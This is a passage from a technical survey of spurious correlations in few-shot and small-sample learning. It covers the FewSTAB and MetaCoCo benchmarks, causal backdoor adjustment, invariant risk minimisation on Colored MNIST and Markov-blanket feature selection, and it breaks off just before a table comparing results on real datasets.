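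The captions are another source of error. Zheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with a second captioning model, and on miniImageNet each model's captions contained only about a third of the attributes found in the other's. Captions may also mention a bird's beak in one photograph and omit it in the next. The procedure then treats the beak as spurious, even though a classifier is right to use it. The two captioning models still produced almost identical rankings of the ten methods. But ProtoNet's five-photograph score on biased tasks was 32.07 per cent with the first model and 29.28 per cent with the second, so the rankings are more dependable than the exact size of any drop.

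The size of the drop is also a poor measure of robustness. BOIL, which adjusts the network's feature-extracting layers to each new task, had the smallest drop, 2.12 points, because its worst-class accuracy was already only 15.21 per cent on random tasks. Zheng and colleagues include BOIL among their examples of methods that have high average accuracy but do badly on biased tasks, though its low worst-class accuracy on random tasks already reveals the weakness. Methods that are better at ordinary few-shot recognition are generally better on the biased tasks too. Across the ten methods, the rankings by worst-class accuracy on random and biased tasks had a correlation of 0.95.

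A newer method, BECLR (2024), had a similar drop, from 55.20 to 37.32 per cent. All these networks learned from fairly small image collections. Zheng and colleagues left out large models that combine images and text because those learn new classes differently.

### Why the gap grows from one photograph to five

The mean drop on miniImageNet was about 7 points with one support photograph per class and 15 with five. Every added photograph repeated the planted attribute, so the experiment doesn't show that more data makes few-shot classifiers rely more on spurious features.

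ProtoNet makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose the features of the i-th support photograph of a lion are the sum of a part a that comes from the lion, a part b that comes from the water, and a remainder e_i that differs from photograph to photograph. The average of k photographs is then

$$\bar{x} = a + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The variance of the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so averaging five photographs mostly cancels random differences in light, pose and scenery. The term b remains because FewSTAB chose all five photographs for their water, so the average still represents a lion in water, only with less noise.

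In a random draw, the water would also vary between photographs and partly cancel out. If three in ten lion photographs show water, all five photographs would show it in only about one draw in 400. Adding photographs at random would therefore supply counterexamples, which the biased tasks exclude by design.

The drop with one photograph is also small because the mean worst-class accuracy on random tasks was only 22.3 per cent to begin with. Relative to accuracy on random tasks, the drop was 32 per cent with one photograph and 34 per cent with five.

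More photographs helped even though all of them were misleading. Mean accuracy on the biased tasks rose from 15.1 to 28.8 per cent, because five photographs also give a better picture of the lion. (Most of the methods also trained on five-photograph tasks before the five-photograph test, which may account for part of the improvement.)

### A hundred classes in 155 contexts

FewSTAB infers attributes from captions, whereas each photograph in MetaCoCo, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has a label for its context as well as its class. MetaCoCo contains 175,637 photographs of 100 classes in 155 contexts, such as "on snow", "in cage" or "red". Zhang and colleagues searched the web for combinations like "dog on grass", collected about a million images and spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable ones. They kept an image only if two annotators agreed on it.

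Most benchmarks for spurious correlations have too few classes to be reused for few-shot learning. Waterbirds has two, so a learner trained on both would have no new class left to learn. A few-shot benchmark also needs enough photographs of the training classes to teach the learner features that transfer to new classes, and enough contexts to pair with all its classes. MetaCoCo uses 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing.

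Few-shot methods do worse on MetaCoCo than on older benchmarks. With five photographs per class and the same type of network, ProtoNet averaged 59.50 per cent accuracy on MetaCoCo, compared with 74.46 per cent on miniImageNet in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues take low scores like this as evidence that the methods can't handle spurious correlations. But the two benchmarks contain different classes and photographs, so MetaCoCo may be harder for other reasons. For example, the objects may be smaller or less typical, or the classes may look more alike.

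Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to measure how well each photograph matches its class name. The average similarity was 0.142 for MetaCoCo and 0.211 for miniImageNet. They attribute MetaCoCo's lower value to the added contexts, which weaken the link between image and label. A small or partly hidden object would also lower the similarity, so this measure has the same weakness as the low scores.

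Zhang and colleagues' comparison of matched and mismatched contexts is better evidence. In a matched task, the query photographs have the same contexts as the support photographs, and in a mismatched task they have different ones. For instance, if the support set shows black keyboards, a mismatched query photograph might show a white one. Each trained model is tested on both kinds of task, with classes from the same pool of 20, so unfamiliar classes or generally poor photographs can't explain a difference in accuracy. Accuracy was higher on the matched tasks, which indicates that the models use the context. They present this result as a chart without exact figures.

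Even this comparison doesn't show that the models use the context instead of the object. A matched photograph resembles the support set in more ways, which would help any classifier that compares whole images. The contexts are also a mixture of scenery, colours and materials. Dogs and horses appear on grass, in water and on snow, but most of the animals are in the training set. The contexts for test classes such as forks, keyboards and curtains are mainly colours and materials. A learner that overcame its reliance on scenery during training might therefore still confuse a silver fork with another silver object.

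Larger networks did not reliably improve accuracy. With five photographs, ProtoNet reached 51.39 per cent using a four-layer network, 59.50 per cent using a twelve-layer one and 57.84 per cent using an eighteen-layer one. The best five-photograph result in the main comparison, 72.36 per cent, came from PUTM, which also uses the unlabelled query photographs when it learns a task. Such methods may benefit from seeing the new objects in more contexts, even without labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the good results of CAN, another method that uses query photographs.

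### Pretrained knowledge as a confounder

Yue, Zhang and colleagues proposed a causal remedy in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020), four years before these benchmarks appeared. They started from the finding that replacing a weak pretrained network with a stronger one raised average few-shot accuracy but lowered accuracy on query photographs that looked unlike the support set. In their example, the support photographs of dogs mostly show yellow grass, so the classifier labels lions on yellow grass as dogs. A stronger network recognises grass and colour more reliably, but lions and dogs are still new to it, so the familiar features can outweigh the unfamiliar ones.

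Their explanation is that pretrained knowledge acts as a confounder. They draw a causal graph with four variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| D | What the network learned in pretraining | None in the graph |
| X | The features that the network extracts from a photograph | D |
| C | A description of those features in terms of what the network already knows, such as "grassy" | D and X |
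| Y | The predicted class | X and C |

The features X influence the prediction Y directly and also through the description C. A second route, X ← D → C → Y, also connects X and Y. It is called a backdoor path because it enters X through an arrow pointing into X. Pretraining (D) shapes both the features and the terms that describe them, so X and Y can be correlated even where X has no effect on Y.

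The standard way to remove a backdoor path is the backdoor adjustment, which is easiest to see with cows and camels. Suppose half of all photographs come from farms, where 90 per cent of the animals are cows, and half from deserts, where 10 per cent are. Suppose also that 95 per cent of farm photographs and 5 per cent of desert photographs show green ground, and that within each region the ground has nothing to do with the animal. (The numbers are invented.) Among photographs with green ground, the share of cows is then

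$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

For beige ground it is 0.14, so the colour of the ground seems to matter a great deal. The adjustment calculates the share of cows separately for each region and then weights the regions by how common they are overall, instead of how common they are among photographs with green ground:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The result for beige ground is also 0.5, so changing the ground has no effect on the label. However, the calculation requires the share of cows on beige farms and in green deserts, and in a set of 100 photographs one would expect only two or three of each. The adjustment still requires counterexamples, because it can only reweight those in the dataset.

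For few-shot learning, Yue and colleagues write the same adjustment as

$$P\big(Y \mid do(X=x)\big) = \sum_{d} P\big(Y \mid X=x,\, D=d,\, C=g(x,d)\big)\,P(D=d)$$

Here do(X = x) means that somebody sets the features to x, much like man(I) in the work of Chalupka and colleagues. Each d is one stratum, or layer, of pretrained knowledge, just as each region was a stratum in the farm example. The function g gives that stratum's description of the photograph.

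### Dividing pretrained knowledge into strata

Photographs come from different regions, but a few-shot learner normally has only one pretrained network, so it isn't obvious what the strata should be. Yue and colleagues propose two ways to define them, and a third that combines the two.

The first version divides the list of features. If a network describes each photograph with 512 numbers, one can cut the list into eight slices of 64. One then ignores the numbers that are almost zero, predicts the class from each slice separately and averages the eight predictions:

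$$P\big(Y \mid do(X=x)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P\big(Y \mid [x]_i\big)$$

where n is the number of slices and [x]_i stands for the remaining numbers in the i-th slice. Suppose only one slice responds to yellow grass and gives a lion a 90 per cent chance of being a dog, while the other seven give it 30 per cent. The average is 37.5 per cent, so the grass no longer decides the answer. But if all eight slices respond to grass, they can all make the same mistake, and averaging won't correct it.

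The second version uses the pretraining classes as strata. For each of the m classes, the method takes the network's estimate P(a_i | x) that the photograph belongs to class a_i, and multiplies it by x̄_i, the average features of that class. It then gives the few-shot classifier a longer list of features:

$$x \;\oplus\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid x)\,\bar{x}_i$$

The symbol ⊕ joins two lists end to end. The added half records which known classes the photograph resembles. The exact adjustment would make a separate prediction for each pretraining class and average the results. Yue and colleagues approximate this by averaging the inputs first, so they need only one prediction. The combined version applies the slices to the joined list.

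Both versions assume equal weights for all strata rather than measuring them. They also use the term "stratum" loosely. In the farm example, a stratum is a set of photographs, and the adjustment compares photographs with and without green ground within that set. A slice of features, however, is part of every photograph's description. Averaging predictions from slices is similar to using an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and can improve accuracy even if the causal graph is wrong.

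Yue and colleagues also claim that learning from many examples approximates a causal intervention, so few-shot learning needs the adjustment mainly because it lacks examples. They mention that a classifier with 550 photographs per class reached 95 per cent accuracy on miniImageNet, compared with 79 per cent for one with five. They argue that, with many photographs, no single feature such as yellow grass dominates a class. This is true for chance correlations, but not if most lions in the whole population stand on yellow grass. The 95 per cent accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier relies on correlations of this second kind, because the test photographs came from the same collection.

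### Testing the adjustment on other data

In Yue and colleagues' original experiments, the adjustment improved every method they added it to. The best versions reached 73.51 per cent accuracy on miniImageNet with one photograph per class and 83.21 per cent with five, both records at the time. On tieredImageNet they reached 83.07 and 88.69 per cent. When the learner trained on general photographs and then had to distinguish bird species, the best results were 50.71 and 64.43 per cent.

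These figures are averages over ordinary tasks. Yue and colleagues also sorted the query photographs by how much they resembled the support set, and they report gains at every level of similarity. That is more informative than an average, but they measured similarity with a pretrained classifier's scores, which don't distinguish a changed background from an unusual-looking animal.

Both 2024 benchmarks retested the adjustment with the same four few-shot methods. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the adjustment was added:

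| Method | MetaCoCo, one photograph | MetaCoCo, five photographs | FewSTAB, one photograph | FewSTAB, five photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −0.67 | +1.02 | −1.24 | +1.12 |
| Matching networks | +0.39 | −0.26 | +0.32 | +1.03 |
| SIB | −0.46 | −0.12 | −2.99 | −0.07 |
| MTL | −0.38 | −0.28 | +2.93 | +3.17 |

The MetaCoCo columns show average accuracy, and the FewSTAB columns show worst-class accuracy on biased miniImageNet tasks. On MetaCoCo, six of the eight changes were negative, but seven of the eight were small enough to be noise. The exception was a gain of 1.02 points for MAML, and even there the two confidence intervals only just failed to overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe a substantial fall in performance on their benchmark. They must mean the low scores in general, because adding the adjustment made almost no difference.

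The FewSTAB results are more varied. MTL, which adapts a pretrained network by learning small changes to it, gained about 3 points in both settings, while SIB lost 3 points with one photograph. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the adjustment is effective overall, with exceptions. MTL's gains are well outside the margin of error, but they don't necessarily mean that it relied less on the planted attributes. A method that improves on all tasks will usually improve on biased ones too, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how the adjusted versions did on random tasks. They used miniImageNet, one of the collections on which Yue and colleagues had reported large gains.

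The MetaCoCo result is strong evidence against the claim that the adjustment improves few-shot methods in general. If the adjustment removed a major source of spurious correlation, it should help on a benchmark full of varied contexts. The result doesn't refute the backdoor adjustment itself, which follows mathematically from a causal graph and is valid whenever the graph is correct and the strata capture the confounder. Either condition could have failed here. Slices of a feature list may not separate the network's learned information about grass from its information about animals.

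The result also doesn't show that pretrained knowledge is harmless. Yue and colleagues found that a stronger network did worse on dissimilar photographs, and that finding stands even though the remedy failed. The test on MetaCoCo might also have missed a real benefit, because a method that ignores context loses a useful clue when the support and query contexts match. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the contexts matched in their test. Reporting the change separately for matched and mismatched tasks would show whether the test hid a benefit.

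### Later causal methods

Later papers have applied causal ideas to few-shot recognition in other ways, but most do not test them on data where the training correlations no longer hold. *Causality-Driven One-Shot Learning for Prostate Cancer Grading from MRI* (2023) adds a module that estimates how the presence of one feature in a scan depends on the presence of another. The module treats an asymmetry in these estimates as a weak sign that one feature causes the other. The paper compares classifiers with and without the module on a public collection of prostate scans, and examines heat maps of the regions that influenced the predictions. A heat map may reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong part of a scan, but neither test changes a spurious feature to see whether the prediction changes too.

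*Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, applies independent component analysis, a statistical technique that separates mixed signals, to CLIP's image features. The aim is to obtain features that each describe one underlying property, so that the few labelled photographs are needed only to identify which properties matter. This addresses the shortage of examples directly, but separating the features doesn't by itself make a classifier ignore the irrelevant ones. If every labelled lion stands on grass, the lion and grass features both fit the labels, so the classifier may still rely on the grass.

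The paper reports higher accuracy on 11 standard datasets and better robustness when the test images differ in kind from the training images. The robustness result comes closer to testing whether the method still works when correlations in the training data no longer hold. However, a general shift changes many properties at once, so this result can't show whether the method relies less on any particular spurious feature.

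*CausalFSFG* (December 2025) deals with fine-grained classes, such as species of birds or models of cars. It treats the support set as the confounder, whereas Yue and colleagues treat pretrained knowledge as the confounder. The FewSTAB experiments provide some evidence for this view, since planting an attribute in the support set more than doubled the mean drop on miniImageNet while the pretrained networks stayed the same. *CausalFSFG* intervenes on both the support photographs and their features, and reports record accuracy on standard collections of birds, dogs and cars. It has not been tested on deliberately biased tasks. Such a test would take little work, because FewSTAB can build these tasks from existing photographs without new labels and has already done so for birds.

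## Looking for relations that hold across environments

The few-shot methods had no record of where their photographs came from. If the training data come from several known environments, a model can look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. They suggest that it could sometimes help with small datasets, but telling a stable relation from an unstable one also takes data.

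### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the handwritten digits of Colored MNIST. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that they flipped a random quarter of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, with a different share of exceptions in each environment. The table shows how often each feature gives the right label, in per cent:

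| Feature | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 80 | 90 | 10 |

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so ERM favours it. A network trained with ERM had an accuracy of 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent in the test environment. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85 per cent on new images from the two training environments, so the network had presumably memorised some of its training images. With IRM, accuracy was 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test environment. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0 per cent in the test environment.

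Group DRO, which minimises the highest error of any group, would not help here if the groups were the two environments. Predictions from colour are wrong at most 20 per cent of the time in either environment, while predictions from shape are wrong 25 per cent of the time, so group DRO would also favour colour. It could work with groups based on colour and label, but choosing those groups requires knowing that colour is the problem. IRM requires only knowing which environment each image came from.

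### What the penalty measures

IRM divides the model into a part Φ that extracts features from the image and a part w that turns the features into a prediction. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where R^e is the average error in environment e. The condition means that, given the features, no other w would do better in any of the environments. If Φ extracts the colour, the best w for the first environment trusts it 80 per cent and the best w for the second trusts it 90 per cent, so no single w is best in both. If Φ extracts the shape, the same w is best in both.

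Enforcing this condition exactly is hard, because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

Φ is now the whole model, w is a single number that multiplies its output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the squared slope of the error with respect to w at w = 1. If making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would reduce the error in some environment, the slope in that environment is not zero and the penalty is positive.

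Suppose a model looks at one yes-or-no feature and gives the label it points to a probability of s, while the feature is actually right with probability q. With the usual loss for classification, the penalty in that environment is

$$\left(\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^2 (s-q)^2$$

A model that predicts from colour with 85 per cent confidence has a penalty of about 0.0075 in each training environment, and one that predicts from shape with 75 per cent confidence has none. Because the colour model has the lower error, the shape model has the lower total loss only if λ is greater than about 19. If the colour were right 84 and 86 per cent of the time instead of 80 and 90, the colour model's penalty would be 25 times smaller.

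The penalty measures only one slope per environment, so too much confidence on some images can offset too little on others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a case with two yes-or-no features, one that is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere and another that is right 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments. Even with more data, IRM with this weaker condition would choose a worse predictor than ERM does, although the original condition would have led to a better one.

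### Seeing the gap with few examples

With n examples per environment, the observed gap between the colour's 90 and 80 per cent has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2}{n}}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}$$

The true gap of 0.1 reaches two standard errors at about 100 examples per environment. With 25, it is only one standard error, so the colour could easily look stable.

The shape also has to look stable, but with n examples per environment, its observed gap has a standard error of about 0.61/√n. For n = 25, that is 12 percentage points, which is more than the true gap for colour. By a normal approximation, the shape would appear less stable than the colour in roughly four out of ten datasets of this size, and in about one out of five with 100 examples per environment.

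Requiring relations to be exactly equal across environments would reject every feature in a finite sample, including the causal ones. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) replaces this requirement with a penalty, whose weight sets the balance between invariance and predictive error.

These calculations assume that the colour and shape are already known. A network has to extract both from pixels, which takes many more examples. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on between 1,000 and 60,000 images from the original Colored MNIST and new variants of it. The original is anti-causal, meaning the spurious feature is an effect of the label. In the confounded variant, the random flip that changes some labels also influences the colour.

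Another variant has covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs differs between environments but the probability of each label given the whole input does not. Its labels contain no flips, and the colour matches the label most of the time in training only because of how Ahuja and colleagues selected the images. The table shows the error in the test environment, in per cent:

| Training images | Covariate shift, ERM | Covariate shift, IRM | Confounded, ERM | Confounded, IRM | Original, ERM | Original, IRM |
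|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 74.7 | 60.4 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 | 72.0 | 32.8 |

On the original dataset, IRM did no better than ERM with up to 5,000 images. The network didn't use the difference in the colour's reliability between environments, although with 2,500 images per environment that difference is ten standard errors, large enough to detect clearly.

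Memorisation is a likely reason. If a network classifies every training image correctly and with high confidence, both s and q in the formula are close to 1 in every environment, so the penalty almost vanishes whichever features the network uses. IRM training ran for 1,000 steps of 512 images each, so the network saw each image hundreds of times in the smallest dataset and only about ten times in the largest. Ahuja and colleagues did not test this explanation.

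In the covariate-shift version, ERM's error fell from 47.3 to 8.2 per cent with more training examples, although colour was just as reliable in the larger training sets. About 15 per cent of the training images were counterexamples to the colour pattern, and because no labels were flipped, shape explains all of them. Part of the improvement must also come from better digit recognition. In the confounded and original versions, by contrast, sixty times as many images made little difference to ERM.

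### Why more data does not rescue ERM

Ahuja and colleagues also derived the sample complexity of both methods. For a finite set of H candidate models, the number of examples that guarantees success with probability 1 − δ is

$$n_{\text{ERM}}=\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{IRM}}=\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

Here L and L′ are upper limits on the loss and its slope. The formula for ERM guarantees an error within ν of the lowest possible error on the training environments, while the formula for IRM guarantees weights within a squared distance ε of those of the ideal predictor, which uses only the stable features.

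Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same model as the data grow. With many candidate models, they also need about the same number of examples, so neither is clearly better. With confounded or anti-causal features, the model with the lowest training error uses the spurious feature. ERM approaches that model as the data grow, so more examples don't remove its bias.

IRM's guarantee requires many examples. Because ε limits the squared distance, halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. With 1,000 candidate models, L′ = 1, ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 17,000 examples, though this is a worst-case figure and IRM may need fewer in practice. The proof also requires linear or polynomial relationships and many environments. In the linear case, the number of environments needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

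Experiments with small tables of numbers were more favourable to IRM. Ahuja and colleagues fitted linear models with ten input variables and two environments, then measured the squared distance from the ideal weights:

| Type of data | 50 examples, ERM | 50 examples, IRM | 2,000 examples, ERM | 2,000 examples, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Confounded | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
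| Anti-causal | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

On the confounded and anti-causal data, IRM's lead was largest with the fewest examples, which supports the suggestion by Arjovsky and colleagues. A model with ten weights can't fit 50 noisy examples exactly, so it can't bring the penalty to zero by memorising them, as a large network can.

However, some of IRM's lead may come from how the models were fitted. ERM used exact least squares, while IRM used a fixed number of small steps. Stopping after a fixed number of steps can keep the weights small, as a penalty on large weights would. Comparing IRM with least squares plus such a penalty would show how much of IRM's lead comes from invariance.

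### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear relation that is stable across the training environments is stable everywhere if there are at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features the model keeps. With 100 inputs and ten features, the bound is 100 environments. They call the result pessimistic because two or three environments were enough in their experiments.

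In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a simple linear model of classification. Some features in this model have the same relation to the label in every environment, and the averages of the others shift between environments. The paper shows that, apart from special cases, IRM's best solution ignores the shifting features if and only if there are more environments than shifting features.

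With data from too few environments, IRM can accept a combination of spurious features as stable. In an invented example, the task is to tell cows from camels, and the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky are both spurious. Both features vary around their averages by the same amount everywhere. For cows, the averages are 2 and 1 in one country and 1 and 2 in another. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so IRM accepts the sum as stable. A third country with averages of 1 and 1 for cows would reveal the problem, because the sum there is only 2. In a country with averages of −1 and −2 for cows, the sum would be −3, and a classifier using it would label cows as camels.

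With too few environments, IRM selects such combinations because they reduce the training error. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a model using only spurious features can have lower error than the ideal predictor in the training environments, if those features are informative enough. They assume unlimited examples from each environment, so collecting more photographs in the same two countries would not help. Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has two environments and only one spurious feature, but a set of X-rays from three hospitals may have dozens.

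For non-linear models, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the spurious features on almost all the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 spurious features, one version of this model differs from the ideal predictor on only about one training example in 270,000. Its penalty is tiny, but in a sufficiently different environment it makes nearly the same predictions as ERM. The proof shows that such models exist and score well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find one.

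Dividing a small dataset into more environments also leaves fewer examples in each. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) notes that when each environment has few examples, the estimates within it are biased, even if the number of environments keeps growing. It suggests merging similar conditions when there are too few examples of each. For instance, 1,000 examples could be divided into ten environments of 100 or fifty of 20, and with fifty environments the standard error of the colour gap in each would be 11 percentage points.

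### Recovering hidden causes from few environments

Causal representation learning is more ambitious than IRM because it aims to recover the hidden causal variables themselves. Lee and colleagues proved in 2026 that this is possible in a linear setting with few environments and a finite number of examples. They assume d hidden variables that influence one another linearly, and a larger number p of measurements, each a weighted sum of the hidden variables. In every environment except one, an intervention holds several hidden variables constant, and the analyst doesn't know which variables these are.

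A variable that stays constant adds no variation to the measurements, so the data vary in fewer directions. The method compares which directions are missing in each environment to determine which variables each intervention held constant and how each variable affects the measurements. It then uses data without interventions, recorded at two noise levels, to determine which hidden variables influence which.

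Telling any two hidden variables apart requires one environment that holds the first constant but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Four interventions are enough for six variables if each variable is constant in a different pair of interventions. Ten interventions can distinguish 252 variables if each is constant in a different set of five. The number of interventions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, whereas methods that intervene on one variable at a time need about as many environments as variables.

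This doesn't contradict the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found, because the environments differ in kind. Holding variables exactly constant, in a different combination each time, reveals much more than arbitrarily shifting their averages. Lee and colleagues have in mind experiments that alter several genes at once, whereas nothing is held constant in photographs from another country.

Their proof also requires that the noise in each hidden variable change by a different factor between the two noise levels, and that the hidden variables not affect the measurements in nearly the same way. The error in the estimated weights then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples. The only earlier error bound they know of shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it would take 16 times as many.

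Few environments does not mean few examples, though. To recover the pattern of causes among the hidden variables, the weakest causal link must be at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\ln(pn)}{n}}$$

multiplied by an unspecified constant. With ten hidden variables, 1,000 measurements and a weakest link of 0.3, this takes about 19,000 examples if the constant is 1.

The result leaves out much of what an image classifier would need. It assumes that the measurements are weighted sums of the hidden variables with no added noise, but pixels are not weighted sums of properties such as an animal's shape. The method also has no label to predict, so it doesn't determine which hidden variables a classifier should use. The main text includes no experiments showing how many examples the method needs in practice.

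### Tests since 2025

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ERM and IRM while varying the number of examples and how much the spurious correlations differ between environments. Both methods improved as the environments became more diverse, and IRM's worst-group accuracy improved more than ERM's. It concludes that methods relying on invariance or group labels are most fragile when there are few examples and the environments are not diverse. This fits the Colored MNIST calculation, in which a smaller gap between environments requires more examples to detect.

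Researchers who test IRM can usually choose how much the environments differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, varies the strength of the spurious correlations from one training environment to another because the method depends on such differences. Someone with data from two similar hospitals has to work with whatever differences exist between them.

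The choice of settings can also decide such comparisons. The overview *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, in large benchmark studies, model selection, data coverage and equal tuning effort can matter as much as the choice of method. IRM is especially hard to tune with little data. A model that uses colour scores well on held-out images from the training environments, so tuning on those images tends to favour a weak penalty. Ahuja and colleagues avoided this in their image experiments by considering only penalty weights (λ) of 10,000 or more. Holding out a whole environment would be a better test, but it would leave one fewer for training.

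In an earlier benchmark study, carefully tuned ERM did as well as the alternatives. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this was because the study's datasets, which people had labelled by looking at the images, were close to covariate shift, where they expect no method to be clearly better. To tell whether IRM is worth trying, they suggest training an ordinary model on each environment separately and checking how much the models disagree. If the environments contain similar kinds of input, strong disagreement may mean that the models rely on spurious features. With 25 examples per environment, however, the models would probably disagree whatever features they used.

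## Selecting causal variables in small tables

The candidate features in a table are already separate columns, unlike in the images on which researchers tested IRM. Choosing among them is still hard if the table has far more columns than rows, as in many gene studies. One prostate cancer dataset has 6,033 columns and 102 rows, so some columns are likely to correlate with the label by chance.

### The Markov blanket

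The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. In an example from *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018), the blanket of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics, which cause the disease, and coughing and fatigue, which the disease causes. It also contains allergy, because allergies cause coughing too. A coughing patient with an allergy is less likely to have cancer than one without.

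A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. This holds if the table includes every common cause of two or more of its variables, and if no causal influences cancel each other out exactly.

Researchers call the search for the Markov blanket "causal feature selection", but only some of the variables in the blanket are causes of the label. A cough, for example, can help predict cancer, but suppressing the cough doesn't cure the cancer. Coughing may also be an unstable predictor, since it would be a weaker sign of cancer during a flu epidemic. The blanket is the best set of variables for predicting the label in the population the data came from, but it may predict less well elsewhere.

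### What an independence test costs

Suppose the table also records stained fingers, which are common among smokers. Stained fingers are correlated with lung cancer in the whole table, but not among smokers alone or non-smokers alone. A conditional independence test checks for this by comparing two variables within each combination of values of the conditioning variables (here, within each smoking group).

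The IAMB algorithm uses such tests to find the blanket. It repeatedly adds the variable most strongly associated with the label, given everything selected so far, until no remaining variable shows an association. Allergy, for instance, has no association with cancer on its own, so the algorithm can add it only after coughing. After this step, IAMB removes any selected variable that is independent of the label given the others.

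A common rule of thumb requires an average of at least five rows in each cell of the comparison:

$$N > 5 \times r_X \times r_C \times r_S$$

Here N is the number of rows, r_X and r_C are the numbers of possible values of the candidate variable and the label, and r_S is the number of combinations of the conditioning variables' values. If all the variables are yes-or-no and there are k conditioning variables, a test needs about 20·2^k rows, which is 640 for five conditioning variables and 20,480 for ten. A table with 102 rows is large enough for at most two conditioning variables.

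IAMB conditions on every variable it has selected, so the number of rows it needs grows exponentially with the size of the blanket. Algorithms such as HITON-MB and MMMB look for a smaller set of selected variables that makes a candidate independent of the label. They can discard stained fingers by conditioning on smoking alone, which takes about 40 rows however many other variables they have selected. However, they may have to run many more tests, because the number of possible conditioning sets doubles with each selected variable.

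### Causal and ordinary selection compared

Ordinary selection methods score each column by its association with the label, and many subtract something for overlap with columns already chosen. They condition on at most one chosen column at a time, so they need fewer rows. To compare the two approaches, Yu and colleagues generated data from ALARM, a known causal network of 37 variables for monitoring patients. The label was heart rate, whose blanket has eight members. The table shows the average number of variables that each method selected, with mRMR as the ordinary method:

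| Method | In the blanket, 5,000 rows | Not in the blanket, 5,000 rows | In the blanket, 50 rows | Not in the blanket, 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAMB | 5.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| MMMB | 8.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| HITON-MB | 8.0 | 0 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| mRMR | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

With 5,000 rows, MMMB and HITON-MB found the exact blanket. With 50 rows, IAMB always stopped after one variable, probably because there were too few rows for a conditional test. Heart rate has three values here, and if the other variables do too, the rule of thumb requires 45 rows for a test without conditioning and 135 for a test with one conditioning variable.

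Yu and colleagues conclude that non-causal methods cope better with small samples, partly because, with 50 rows, classifiers were most accurate when trained on the variables mRMR selected. But a nearest-neighbour classifier was 95.4 per cent accurate with mRMR and 95.0 per cent with the causal method MMMB, a difference much smaller than the variation between the ten training sets. Yu and colleagues also gave mRMR the number of variables to select, which an analyst wouldn't normally know. In a second comparison, causal methods that look only for direct causes and effects reached 96.7 per cent, compared with 96.3 for mRMR when it was set to select five variables. Looking for only this part of the Markov blanket may therefore suit a small table better than looking for all of it.

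The ordinary methods had a clearer lead on six real datasets with many columns and few rows. This table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier, naive Bayes, with the best of five causal methods and the best of three ordinary ones:

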